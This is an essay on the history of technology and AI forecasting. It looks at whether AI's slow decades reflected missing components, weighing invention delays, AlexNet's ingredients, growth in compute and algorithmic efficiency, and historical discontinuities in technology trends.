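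Another reader objected to the analogy by proposing nuclear fusion as a counterexample. No fusion plant yet supplies a power grid, although physicists have known for decades that they need enough heat and pressure and a way to control the hot gas. An optimist could have said that only the details were left. A defender of the analogy can answer that fusion's components aren't good enough yet. That may be true, but it also shows how hard it is to know in advance that only details remain.

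Another reader pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, so flight may be an easier problem. This is a reason for caution, though things that are hard for evolution can be easy for engineers, such as wheels, which no animal has.

A third objection was that Leonardo da Vinci could have made the optimist's argument four hundred years too early. He could have argued from birds that flying machines were possible, but he had no engines, so he couldn't have said that engines were close to matching bird muscle. The analogy is only useful to someone who can measure the limiting component.

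Kokotajlo himself calls the case of flight weak evidence. He wanted a study of many attempts to build things that have a natural counterpart, to find out whether flight was typical.

### What it takes to show that an invention had to wait

It is easy to claim that an invention had to wait for something, and much harder to show it. Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, proposes a standard in *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*. His best example is the electronic computer, because four things were true of it:

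- People badly wanted one, for economic and military reasons.
- Several people had already tried, and some of their machines worked.
- The earlier machines fell short on something measurable, which was speed.
- A new component, the vacuum tube, improved speed roughly a thousandfold.

The Harvard Mark I calculated with electromechanical switches and was probably not much faster than a person with a mechanical calculator. The later ENIAC, completed in 1945, used more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. It was about 600 times faster than the Mark I at division and over 2,000 times faster at multiplication.

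Charles Babbage had begun to design a general-purpose mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, a century earlier. Crawford points out that Babbage never finished the design, and argues that nobody could have built it with the technology of the time. He also argues that the small steam turbine that Hero of Alexandria described in antiquity was too weak for practical work. By one analysis, James Watt's steam engine produced 250,000 times more torque.

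In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed a working version of the calculating section of Babbage's simpler machine, the Difference Engine, using parts no more precise than he could have obtained. People had long believed that his contemporaries couldn't have made parts precise enough. The Difference Engine was a calculator rather than a programmable computer, so this doesn't refute Crawford, but it is a reason to distrust confident claims about what an earlier age couldn't build.

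Even ENIAC doesn't show that inventions appear promptly once their components are ready. The vacuum tube amplifier dates from 1907, 38 years earlier. Crawford thinks engineers may also have had to wait for more reliable tubes, but he isn't sure. After 1907 they may have lacked only an insight.

During its slow decades, AI clearly met the first two of Crawford's conditions, since people wanted it and made many partly successful attempts. Chess also met the third, because how well the programs played closely tracked computing power. For most of AI, researchers disagree about which missing component held the earlier systems back.

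Some inventions are held back by the price of a component rather than by a missing capability. *Two Kinds of Technology Change* uses the printing press as its example. Movable type existed in China by about 1050. But in Europe, a single 150-page book on parchment took the skins of twelve sheep, and the parchment cost far more than the writing. A cheaper way of putting words on the page would have saved little. When paper became cheap after 1300, writing became the main expense, and Gutenberg was printing within about a century and a half.

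By contrast, people wanted aeroplanes and light bulbs before anyone had made practical ones. Many inventors tried and failed, and customers adopted both quickly once they worked. Few people attempt an invention that is held back only by its price, because they have little reason to try. But when a necessary capability is missing, able people can try and fail for a long time, and AI's history looks much more like this.

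Breakthroughs often depend on both a technical advance and a fall in price. Critics of the printing example point out that Gutenberg also made a technical advance by finding a cheap way to cast durable metal type. They add that paper became cheap partly because of better mills, so a fall in price can itself result from an invention elsewhere. The Bakers' speech recogniser also depended partly on price, since it ran on a mainframe long before customers could afford a computer fast enough for it.

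### How long inventions have waited

Single cases can't show how long inventions usually take to appear once they become possible. In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, tried to measure this delay for about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970, a list he had compiled using a Wikipedia timeline for his earlier *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* He asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, when people could first have made each one, and obtained dates for 166.

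The model gave an "earliest plausible" date and an "earliest straightforward" date for each invention. The earliest plausible date was within 50 years of the real date for 64% of the inventions, compared with 90% for the earliest straightforward date.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the typical wait. Suppose every invention, once possible, has the same constant chance of appearing each year. If 36% of inventions are still missing after 50 years, half appear within about 34 years. If only 10% are still missing, half appear within about 15 years. Real inventions don't all have the same chance, so these medians are only a guide.

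Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) takes Potter's results as reassuring, since they suggest that people invent most useful things fairly soon after they become possible. It says that engines had enough power for their weight by about 1880 and that an aeroplane first became feasible in the late 1880s, about fifteen years before the Wrights flew.

But fifty years is also the length of AI's slow period. If researchers could have built human-level AI in 1956 and had managed it in 2006, it would have counted under Potter's measure as an invention that arrived within fifty years. So the study can't show whether AI lacked a necessary component in those decades or researchers were slow to find the right idea.

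The list also mixes different eras. In The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Crawford argues that the normal wait has shrunk from centuries in the distant past to several decades in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and to years for recent inventions. He attributes this to better communication, larger markets and more people doing research. If he is right, a 50-year band is too wide to be much use for anything invented after 1900, and a median from the whole list will probably overstate the wait for a modern technology.

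The dates are a language model's estimates. The model learned from histories that explain why each invention appeared when it did, so its estimates of when an invention first became possible may be too late. They could also be too early, making the wait look too long, if the model overlooks a newer part. Crawford, for example, described an early bicycle as a machine of wood and iron, both ancient materials, and a reader then told him that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, which are much newer. Potter published his prompt and the full output for each invention, so other people can check the dates.

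A bigger problem is that the list contains only inventions that succeeded. Suppose 300 inventions became straightforward, 150 appeared within 50 years, 16 appeared later, and nobody ever made the other 134. A list of the 166 successes would show 90% arriving within 50 years, but the true share would be 50%. Potter's figures describe how long successful inventions took to appear, while a forecaster wants to know how likely an invention is to appear once its components are ready.

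Some successful inventions came long after they were possible. Marginal Revolution lists the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as very far behind their time, and canning and the Jacquard loom as slightly less so. The first stethoscope was a rolled-up sheet of paper, and a confectioner made the first canned food by sealing food in glass and boiling it. Both inventions needed someone with the idea and a reason to try it, and it is hard to name a missing component that delayed either one.

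### Inventions made more than once

Simultaneous invention is another kind of evidence, and it doesn't depend on estimating when an invention became possible. If an invention becomes possible when its last component matures, several people should be able to complete it at about the same time, because the component becomes available to all of them. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They argued that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

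*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* suggests that multiple invention is normal for important inventions. Of the 190 inventions on Potter's list, 105 had more than one serious effort or workable description. In 72 cases more than one person succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper before Cyrus McCormick ran his in America in 1831.

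Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010) describes a test in which rivals couldn't copy one another. During the Second World War, teams in several countries worked on nuclear reactions in secret, and six of them independently derived the formula for the conditions a chain reaction needs. The teams wrote it differently, and four treated it as mere theory. Their shared knowledge seems to have made it very likely that they would find the formula, but not that they would all do the same thing with it.

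Kelly also cites a study of patent disputes by the economist Adam Jaffe. In 45% of the disputes, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70% within a year. These percentages cover only inventions that two parties were already disputing, so they are much higher than they would be for inventions in general.

Others have criticised the evidence from lists. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics said Ogburn and Thomas were vague about what counts as the same invention. Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of examples shows only that simultaneous discovery can happen. Researchers who tried to measure it across whole fields found rates of about 2 to 3% for scientific papers. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of American patents.

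Clancy thinks the difference comes mostly from importance. More people work on problems they know are important. If a discovery has a 2 to 3% chance each year of occurring to someone else, the chance that nobody else makes it within twenty years is 54 to 67%. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 12%. The higher rate fits AI better than the figures for ordinary papers do, since researchers have known since 1956 that human-level AI would be important. But discoveries whose importance nobody sees beforehand are at most risk of a long delay, and a method that AI needs could be one of them.

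Counts of how many people made each discovery also suggest how many possible discoveries nobody made. The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists, including Ogburn and Thomas's, into 1,546 cases. Kelly reports that the numbers of discoveries with two, three or more discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of success.

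A Poisson distribution also includes feasible inventions that nobody made, which a list of inventions cannot contain. On Potter's list, 38% of the inventions had more than one success or near-success. If every feasible invention had the same odds and the number of inventors followed a Poisson distribution, the average feasible invention had about 0.9 inventors, and about 41% had none at the time. This is a crude calculation from a list of famous successes, but it shows that simultaneous invention can be frequent even when people miss many things they could have made.

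Simultaneous invention doesn't show that a newly matured component was the shared cause. Several people may start work on a problem because it has become urgent, or because they read the same paper. Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection after reading Malthus on population, and neither was waiting for better equipment.

### Naming the component afterwards

Once an invention exists, somebody can nearly always name a component that had been missing. Crawford used to be surprised that navies didn't signal with flags until the late 1700s, since flags are ancient and the need was obvious. He then learned that sailors needed telescopes on board to read them, so the delay was much shorter than he had thought. The late invention of the bicycle no longer surprises him either. He writes in The Roots of Progress that he can't immediately think of a gap his model fails to explain.

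In his model, an invention must first be technically possible and have a market. A normal delay follows while people get the idea, find money and experiment. He considers the fifty years between Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's a normal delay, as well as the decade or more between the discovery of penicillin and its use as a drug. One reader objected that the model isn't really falsifiable, because social conditions can account for any delay that technology doesn't. The objection seems right when the model is used to explain single cases. Investigators who find a long gap also tend to keep looking until they find a missing part, while few people investigate an invention that seems to have arrived on time.

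The view is easier to test when someone names the missing component before it matures. In the 1970s, Moravec named computing power as the missing component for AI. The fastest supercomputer passed his estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, but human-level AI didn't follow. This doesn't settle whether he named the right component, because many of the inventions on Potter's list appeared more than two decades after they became possible.

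## What ended the slow period: hardware, data or ideas

Most accounts date the end of AI's slow decades to 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, easily won a contest in recognising objects in photographs. If that win required a new idea as well as faster chips and more data, the next advance may be as hard to foresee as this one was, however quickly computing power and data grow.

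### The parts of AlexNet

The first neural networks had a single layer of simulated neurons and could do little. Networks with several layers were expected to do more, but in the 1960s nobody knew how to train them efficiently, because changing one connection in the middle had complicated effects on the output. Backpropagation solved this by calculating how a small change to each connection in the last layer would affect the error, then using those results to do the same for the layer before, and so on back to the first layer. It then adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

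Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation in 1986, though others had found the basic idea earlier, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Yann LeCun used it to train convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image. By the mid-1990s, banks were using his networks to read cheques. But the networks did badly on larger, more complex images, and many researchers moved on to other methods.

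| Component | Available from | How AlexNet used it |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | To train eight layers |
| Convolutional networks | About 1989 | With 60 million adjustable numbers (parameters), compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998 |
| Graphics chips that can run other programs | 2006 | To train hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor |
| ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs | 2009 | To learn from 1.2 million examples |

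ImageNet's creators ran a yearly contest in which a program made five guesses about each photograph and scored a point if any was right. The 2010 and 2011 winners used an older method, and the second was barely better than the first. In 2012 AlexNet was wrong about 15% of the time, compared with about 25% for the 2011 winner. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) also reports that on the 2010 photographs AlexNet's five guesses were all wrong 17.0% of the time, and its top guess was wrong 37.5% of the time.

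Little of AlexNet's design was new. Understanding AI found that, apart from size, it differed little in structure from LeCun's networks of the 1990s. The Toronto team did use one recent idea, dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network can't just memorise its examples. Dropout mainly helps networks big enough to do that, and few people could train such networks before.

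Nobody could have trained AlexNet in the slow decades. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken roughly 15,000 years on what Moravec describes as a typical AI computer of 1990. But computing power alone doesn't explain AlexNet's result. Epoch's list of models includes another vision system, from July 2012, that learned from unlabelled images and used slightly more compute.

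ImageNet is harder to classify as a maturing input, because it required someone to believe that such a collection was worth making, as well as several recent technologies. Its creator, Fei-Fei Li, took candidate photographs from Google's image search and paid people to check them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Her team had calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the photographs, and using the marketplace cut this to two. But a mentor told Li that she had taken the idea too far, and she recalls that before ImageNet people "did not believe in data".

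AI had even less to do with the development of programmable graphics chips. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, hoped scientists would use them for work like weather simulation and oil exploration. The chips turned out to suit neural networks because backpropagation splits easily into many small calculations that a graphics chip can do at the same time.

The last item in the table was ready in 2009, and AlexNet followed three years later. The missing-components view predicts such a short wait. But the contest results gave little warning of AlexNet, and at the end of 2011 even Li wondered whether she had lost her bet.

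### Old algorithms and new datasets

The scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross argues that data has often been the limiting factor. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he compares the ages of the main algorithm and main dataset behind each of six famous advances.

| Advance | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Recordings of *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
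| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion words and word fragments from the web and news | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects almost as well as people, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
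| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over 50 Atari games | 2 |

At the time of the breakthroughs, the algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggests that the algorithms for many breakthroughs had already been published, but researchers lacked a large and good enough dataset to demonstrate what they could do.

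Six cases is a small sample, and he chose them knowing they had succeeded. The table omits large collections of data that led to no breakthrough, such as Cyc's millions of hand-written rules.

Wissner-Gross also uses different rules for the two columns, dating each algorithm from an early ancestor but often dating the data from its latest version. He counts Watson's documents as one year old because they were last updated a year earlier. If he had dated GoogLeNet's algorithm from AlexNet instead of the first convolutional networks, it would have been two years old, and newer than the dataset. The Atari games were already decades old, and the new part was a package that let programs play them.

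The table has no column for hardware. If it did, that column would probably look much like the one for data, because people replace computers often and most of these systems ran on fairly new ones. Deep Blue's success is especially odd to credit to data, since the strength of chess programs has closely followed computing power.

People may also collect data because success already looks near. Google gathered its text in the same year as its translation breakthrough, presumably because it had a method that could use the text. ImageNet is the best counterexample, since Li built it when most of her colleagues expected little from it.

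Soon after the Atari result, Wissner-Gross also predicted that the right datasets might be all that machines needed to pass human examinations or write long creative works within a few years. Language models have since passed many such examinations, and they couldn't have done so without huge collections of text. Data was therefore a large part of what was missing in 2015, but not all of it. GPT-3 also used a kind of network that researchers introduced in 2017, and its training took about 800 times as much compute as the first version of AlphaGo in 2015.

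### How fast training compute has grown

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compiles estimates of the compute used to train 123 milestone systems. Training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, roughly as fast as chips improved, and just under every six months from 2010 to 2022. Over a decade, the earlier rate multiplies compute by about 50 and the later one by about two million.

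The estimate of the earlier doubling time uses only 19 systems from 58 years, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 29 months. But the change afterwards is far too large for the small sample to explain. Around 2010, compute began to grow faster, without a sudden jump in the amount used. The results barely change if the new period starts in 2012 instead.

Training compute for the leading language models has continued to grow rapidly, by about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Together, these imply compute growth of about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49), so roughly three-quarters of the growth, counted in doublings, comes from spending.

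Compute was partly a cause of AI's progress and partly a consequence of it, which matters for the idea that maturing inputs ended the slow period. Chips had been improving quickly for decades, but after 2010 people began spending much more on training, partly because it had begun to produce results worth paying for. Within months of AlexNet's win, Google paid $44 million for a company that Hinton and his students had formed.

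Hanson's question to Moravec about whose computer matters applies here too. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the largest training runs deserve the most attention because they are the most likely to advance the frontier. But Garfinkel points out in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that growth in these runs may be a poor guide to future progress if progress depends on the compute available to talented researchers in general.

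Each answer seems to fit a different period. AlexNet ran on two gaming graphics cards, so in 2012 it mattered that a university laboratory could afford a lot of computation. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies trained systems with 100 to 1,000 times the compute of systems on the existing trend, an amount few universities could have matched.

Garfinkel also draws a pessimistic conclusion from rapid growth in compute. Someone who learns that compute grew faster than they had thought should conclude that each increase produced less progress than they had thought. On this reading, the progress since 2010 is less impressive given how much compute it took.

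Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, question whether AI research ever departed from its usual rate of growth. They model its output as *Y* = *AK*^0.2 *L*^0.8, where *K* is the available computing, *L* is the number of people in relevant jobs and *A* stands for everything else. The exponents come from the share of research organisations' spending that goes to pay. Doubling the computing alone raises output by only 15%, so computing that doubles every two years would by itself double output every ten years. The numbers of AI papers and patents did double about every ten years, and the AI winters don't stand out as exceptions.

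Papers and patents measure research activity, though, and a field can publish steadily while its machines remain unable to do much. An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from tests of AI performance doubles every 2.5 to 3 years. They also assume that AI's share of all computing stayed constant, but acknowledge that it has probably grown a lot recently. The model is useful evidence that researchers kept working through the slow decades, but much weaker evidence about why their work began to succeed.

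### Measuring the contribution of algorithms

Compute is fairly easy to count, but researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress indirectly, by asking how much less compute it takes to reach the same result as before. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that training a network to AlexNet's level took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. That figure may seriously understate the progress, because it includes only improvements made after machines had reached that level. Perhaps no realistic amount of compute would have been enough to reach it with the methods of 1980.

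*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) used data on hundreds of systems to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. The compute that developers used grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the progress and algorithms for about two-fifths.

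That division is much less certain than it sounds. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho explains several of the problems with it. His model assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, and a critic calculated that correcting this might make the yearly rate as much as nine times slower. Comparing models that perform equally well is simpler but can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the improvement would be 5¹², or about 240 million times.

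Ho's best guess is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Agreement between studies isn't always reassuring either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates with halving times of six to eight months measure different things. Two are about the cost of training a model, and the third is about the cost of running one.

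### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small language models with one improvement removed at a time and measured how much extra compute each model needed to catch up. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but using all the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. Even after including published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, they could account for only about 76-fold.

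They then tested whether the gains depended on the amount of compute by comparing the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

Suppose that a model's reducible error is *a*/*C*^*b* after training with compute *C* by the old method, and *a*′/*C*^*b*′ by the new one. Setting the two errors equal shows that the new method can match the old one with compute *C*/*f*, where *f* is proportional to *C*^(1 − *b*/*b*′). If the exponents are equal, *f* is the same at every scale. If the old exponent is two-thirds of the new one, *f* grows as the cube root of *C*, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes *f* ten times larger.

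In this example, if developers increase compute 4.1-fold a year, the measured saving grows by 60% a year even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a similar rate, 63%, for a recent kind of Transformer compared with an LSTM. The same models have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer. The apparent speed of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the older method used for comparison.

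Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues get a total gain of 3,360-fold:

- The move from the LSTM to the early Transformer gives 352-fold.
- A better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it reads gives 3.7-fold.
- All the other improvements they counted give 2.6-fold.

The first two, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain, counted in factors of ten. The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5.

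These results count somewhat against Hanson's argument that AI improves through thousands of small steps, since the Transformer looks like the kind of single big innovation he doubted. But in 2017, the extrapolated gain from it was only about 77-fold. Much of its later advantage came from growth in compute, so its success reflects both a great idea and a maturing input.

A method that helps only large models looks unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers may need a lot of compute to discover it as well as to benefit from it. This is another reason progress might depend on the largest budgets.

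*Algorithmic progress in language models* had found almost no sign of such changes in the exponents. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also assumes in its main estimates that gains are the same at every scale, though it acknowledges they might not be. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) instead treats as conclusive the new evidence that algorithmic gains have been larger at larger scales. It describes an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless until there is enough compute to use them.

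"Conclusive" seems too strong. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so applying their results to recent models means extrapolating to about 100,000 times more compute. Over that range, a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, while many people have spent years working out how to scale Transformers. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

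Even if the gap is real, it may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Laboratories that expected to keep buying more compute had good reason to choose methods that work best with a lot of it. If compute had stopped growing in 2012, some of them might have found methods that get more out of small models. The experiments can't test this, because they cover only methods that people developed.

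### Frontier models, small models and data

The credit algorithms get also depends on which models a study examines. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effects of scale, methods shared across the industry, and methods private to particular companies. Over the period it covers, the training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold, which alone can account for all their improvement. But the study also examines the smallest models that could score at least 15% on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Over time, better methods allowed these models to use less compute and score slightly higher.

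The two findings are compatible. Compute has mostly set the highest level that AI can reach, and better methods have then reduced the compute needed to reach that level again. The first finding is probably more relevant to forecasting human-level AI, but it comes from a recent period in which everyone was already using neural networks, so it can't show that more compute would have achieved the same with the methods of 1980.

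Better data may account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that the term is misleading when it covers everything except compute. Developers used to train models on text taken almost directly from the web, but they now filter it heavily and add examples generated by other models. The amount of training data has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

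Patel and Han compared the gains from newer training text and newer training methods in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training method and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy tasks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 method with the 2025 method cut it by a factor of 3.7. The yearly gain they report for changing both compounds to only about 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

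Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on methods hardly mattered. Its main value may have been to make huge training runs possible, since large models can become unstable or run out of memory in ways that small ones don't. Carefully filtered text may also help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a fifty-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run in Epoch's list of key findings.

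But data helps to explain why models recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI, which observed this, thinks better data is a more likely reason than methods that depend on scale.

### The hardware lottery

A good idea can also fail because it doesn't suit the machines of its time. In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that an idea sometimes wins because it fits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. They were poorly suited to ordinary processors, which are good at doing one step after another, and this favoured other approaches to AI for decades.

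If Hooker is right, "hardware or ideas" is a slightly misleading choice. Researchers had the main ideas behind AlexNet by about 1989, but most researchers reasonably judged those ideas by how well they worked on the computers available. Hooker's point goes further than Moravec's about the years at 1 MIPS, because the type of chip mattered as well as its speed, and faster chips of the same type might not have been enough.

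The Transformer seems to have won this lottery too, since it can process a whole passage at once during training, while an LSTM has to go through it in order. But this can't be its only advantage. Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations instead of hours, which removed any benefit from keeping a graphics chip busy, and the Transformer still did better. The lottery could also have helped indirectly, because Transformers run well on existing chips and far more people have therefore worked on improving them.

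The claim is hard to test, because nobody can see how well a neglected idea would have done on a machine that nobody built. But it makes failure weaker evidence against a method, as neural networks showed. It also makes the next advance harder to foresee, because a forecaster who tracks only the growth of today's chips will miss any idea that needs a different kind of chip.

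## How often slow trends have broken suddenly

A forecaster who can't foresee AI's next big idea can still ask how often slow trends in other technologies have broken suddenly. If this happens often, a slow record is weak evidence of a slow future, whatever held AI back. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), expanded until 2020, gives a detailed count of discontinuities, which are single advances worth many years of progress at the earlier rate.

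### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers choose a measure, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and collect its past records. They fit a straight line or exponential curve to those records, then work out how many years ahead of the trend each new record arrived.

From 1841 to 1909, the record average speed for an Atlantic crossing rose from about 11 knots to 26, or 0.22 knots a year. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop transatlantic flight, averaging about 106 knots, 80 knots above the old record. At 0.22 knots a year, that gain would have taken about 361 years. It took ten, so the flight came about 351 years ahead of the trend.

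The result depends on which curve is used for the earlier trend. If ships' speed was growing by a constant percentage, about 1.3% a year, the same flight was only about 101 years early. The choice of curve matters even more for the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would reach infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

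AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the new record was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Without this check, sparse data can produce absurd results, such as putting Columbus's second voyage 1,465 years ahead of a trend in Atlantic crossings that had barely begun.

The method leaves out things that appear for the first time. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that the number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress. It argues that if such a first appearance matters, some broader measure that people were already improving should jump too. For example, the first robot that could do all housework would also cause a sudden drop in the cost of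 getting a house cleaned.

### What the count found

The project studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

| Kind of discontinuity | Trends with at least one | Total found |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 | 88 |
| At least 100 years | 15 | 39 |
| Robust, of either size | 16 | 20 |
| Robust and at least 100 years | 12 | 14 |

AI Impacts also counts events, and it traces the 88 discontinuities to 63 of them, because one event can break several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser, for instance, broke trends in three measures of height. Ten of the events were large and robust, five were moderate and robust, and 48 broke trends too unclear for the break to be remarkable. Some summaries combine the last two groups and so mention ten events and 53 others.

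*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end, and the project's main page also gives 38. The earlier page on AGI mentions only about five verified discontinuities of more than ten years and calls the base rate extremely low. By 2020 Grace thought discontinuities were more common than she had believed. The team had found many where it wasn't looking for them, and its more systematic method also picked up jumps that didn't look remarkable to the naked eye.

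About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. These discontinuities occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly 5% over fifty years. They accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers sought out trends that looked likely to contain jumps and offered a bounty for suggestions. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound. The bound is loose partly because the team examined only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the rest.

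### The ten large jumps

| Event | Measure | Approximate years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 230 |
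| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Several of these jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wrights' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. An aeroplane that could cross the Atlantic at that speed in 1903 would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly that far until 1919, so sixteen years of gains in their speed showed up in the Atlantic record all at once.

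Missiles are a similar case. An unpowered object has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest, so the first missile that could do it had to be far faster than any aeroplane of the time. Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. These two cases support the idea that steady growth in a component can produce a sudden result.

Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors came from new science, which is much harder to predict from past trends. Chemical explosives had improved about fourfold in the thousand years before physicists discovered fission. Early nuclear bombs then released thousands of times more energy for their weight. The accepted theory of superconductors seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but researchers tried a new family of ceramics and soon achieved it above 90 kelvin.

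Other jumps owed more to one person's ambition or an unusual purpose, so they are weak evidence of how fast technology was advancing. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun had a small shell and poor accuracy, and Grace suggests that people could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to.

A technology can also jump ahead on one measure without improving on another. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was much faster than a ship for a short message, but slower for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

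Grace and her colleagues recorded whether each trend was moving before it broke. Nine of the ten events followed progress within the previous twenty years. The exception is the Pyramid of Djoser, which came 1,350 years after the previous record. So most of the large jumps interrupted slow but continuing progress, partly because a jump from a stagnant trend is less likely to count as "robust", since there is no clear rate of progress to compare it with. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of trend as the tallest structure ever built, but it didn't count as robust on that measure because there had been so little recent progress.

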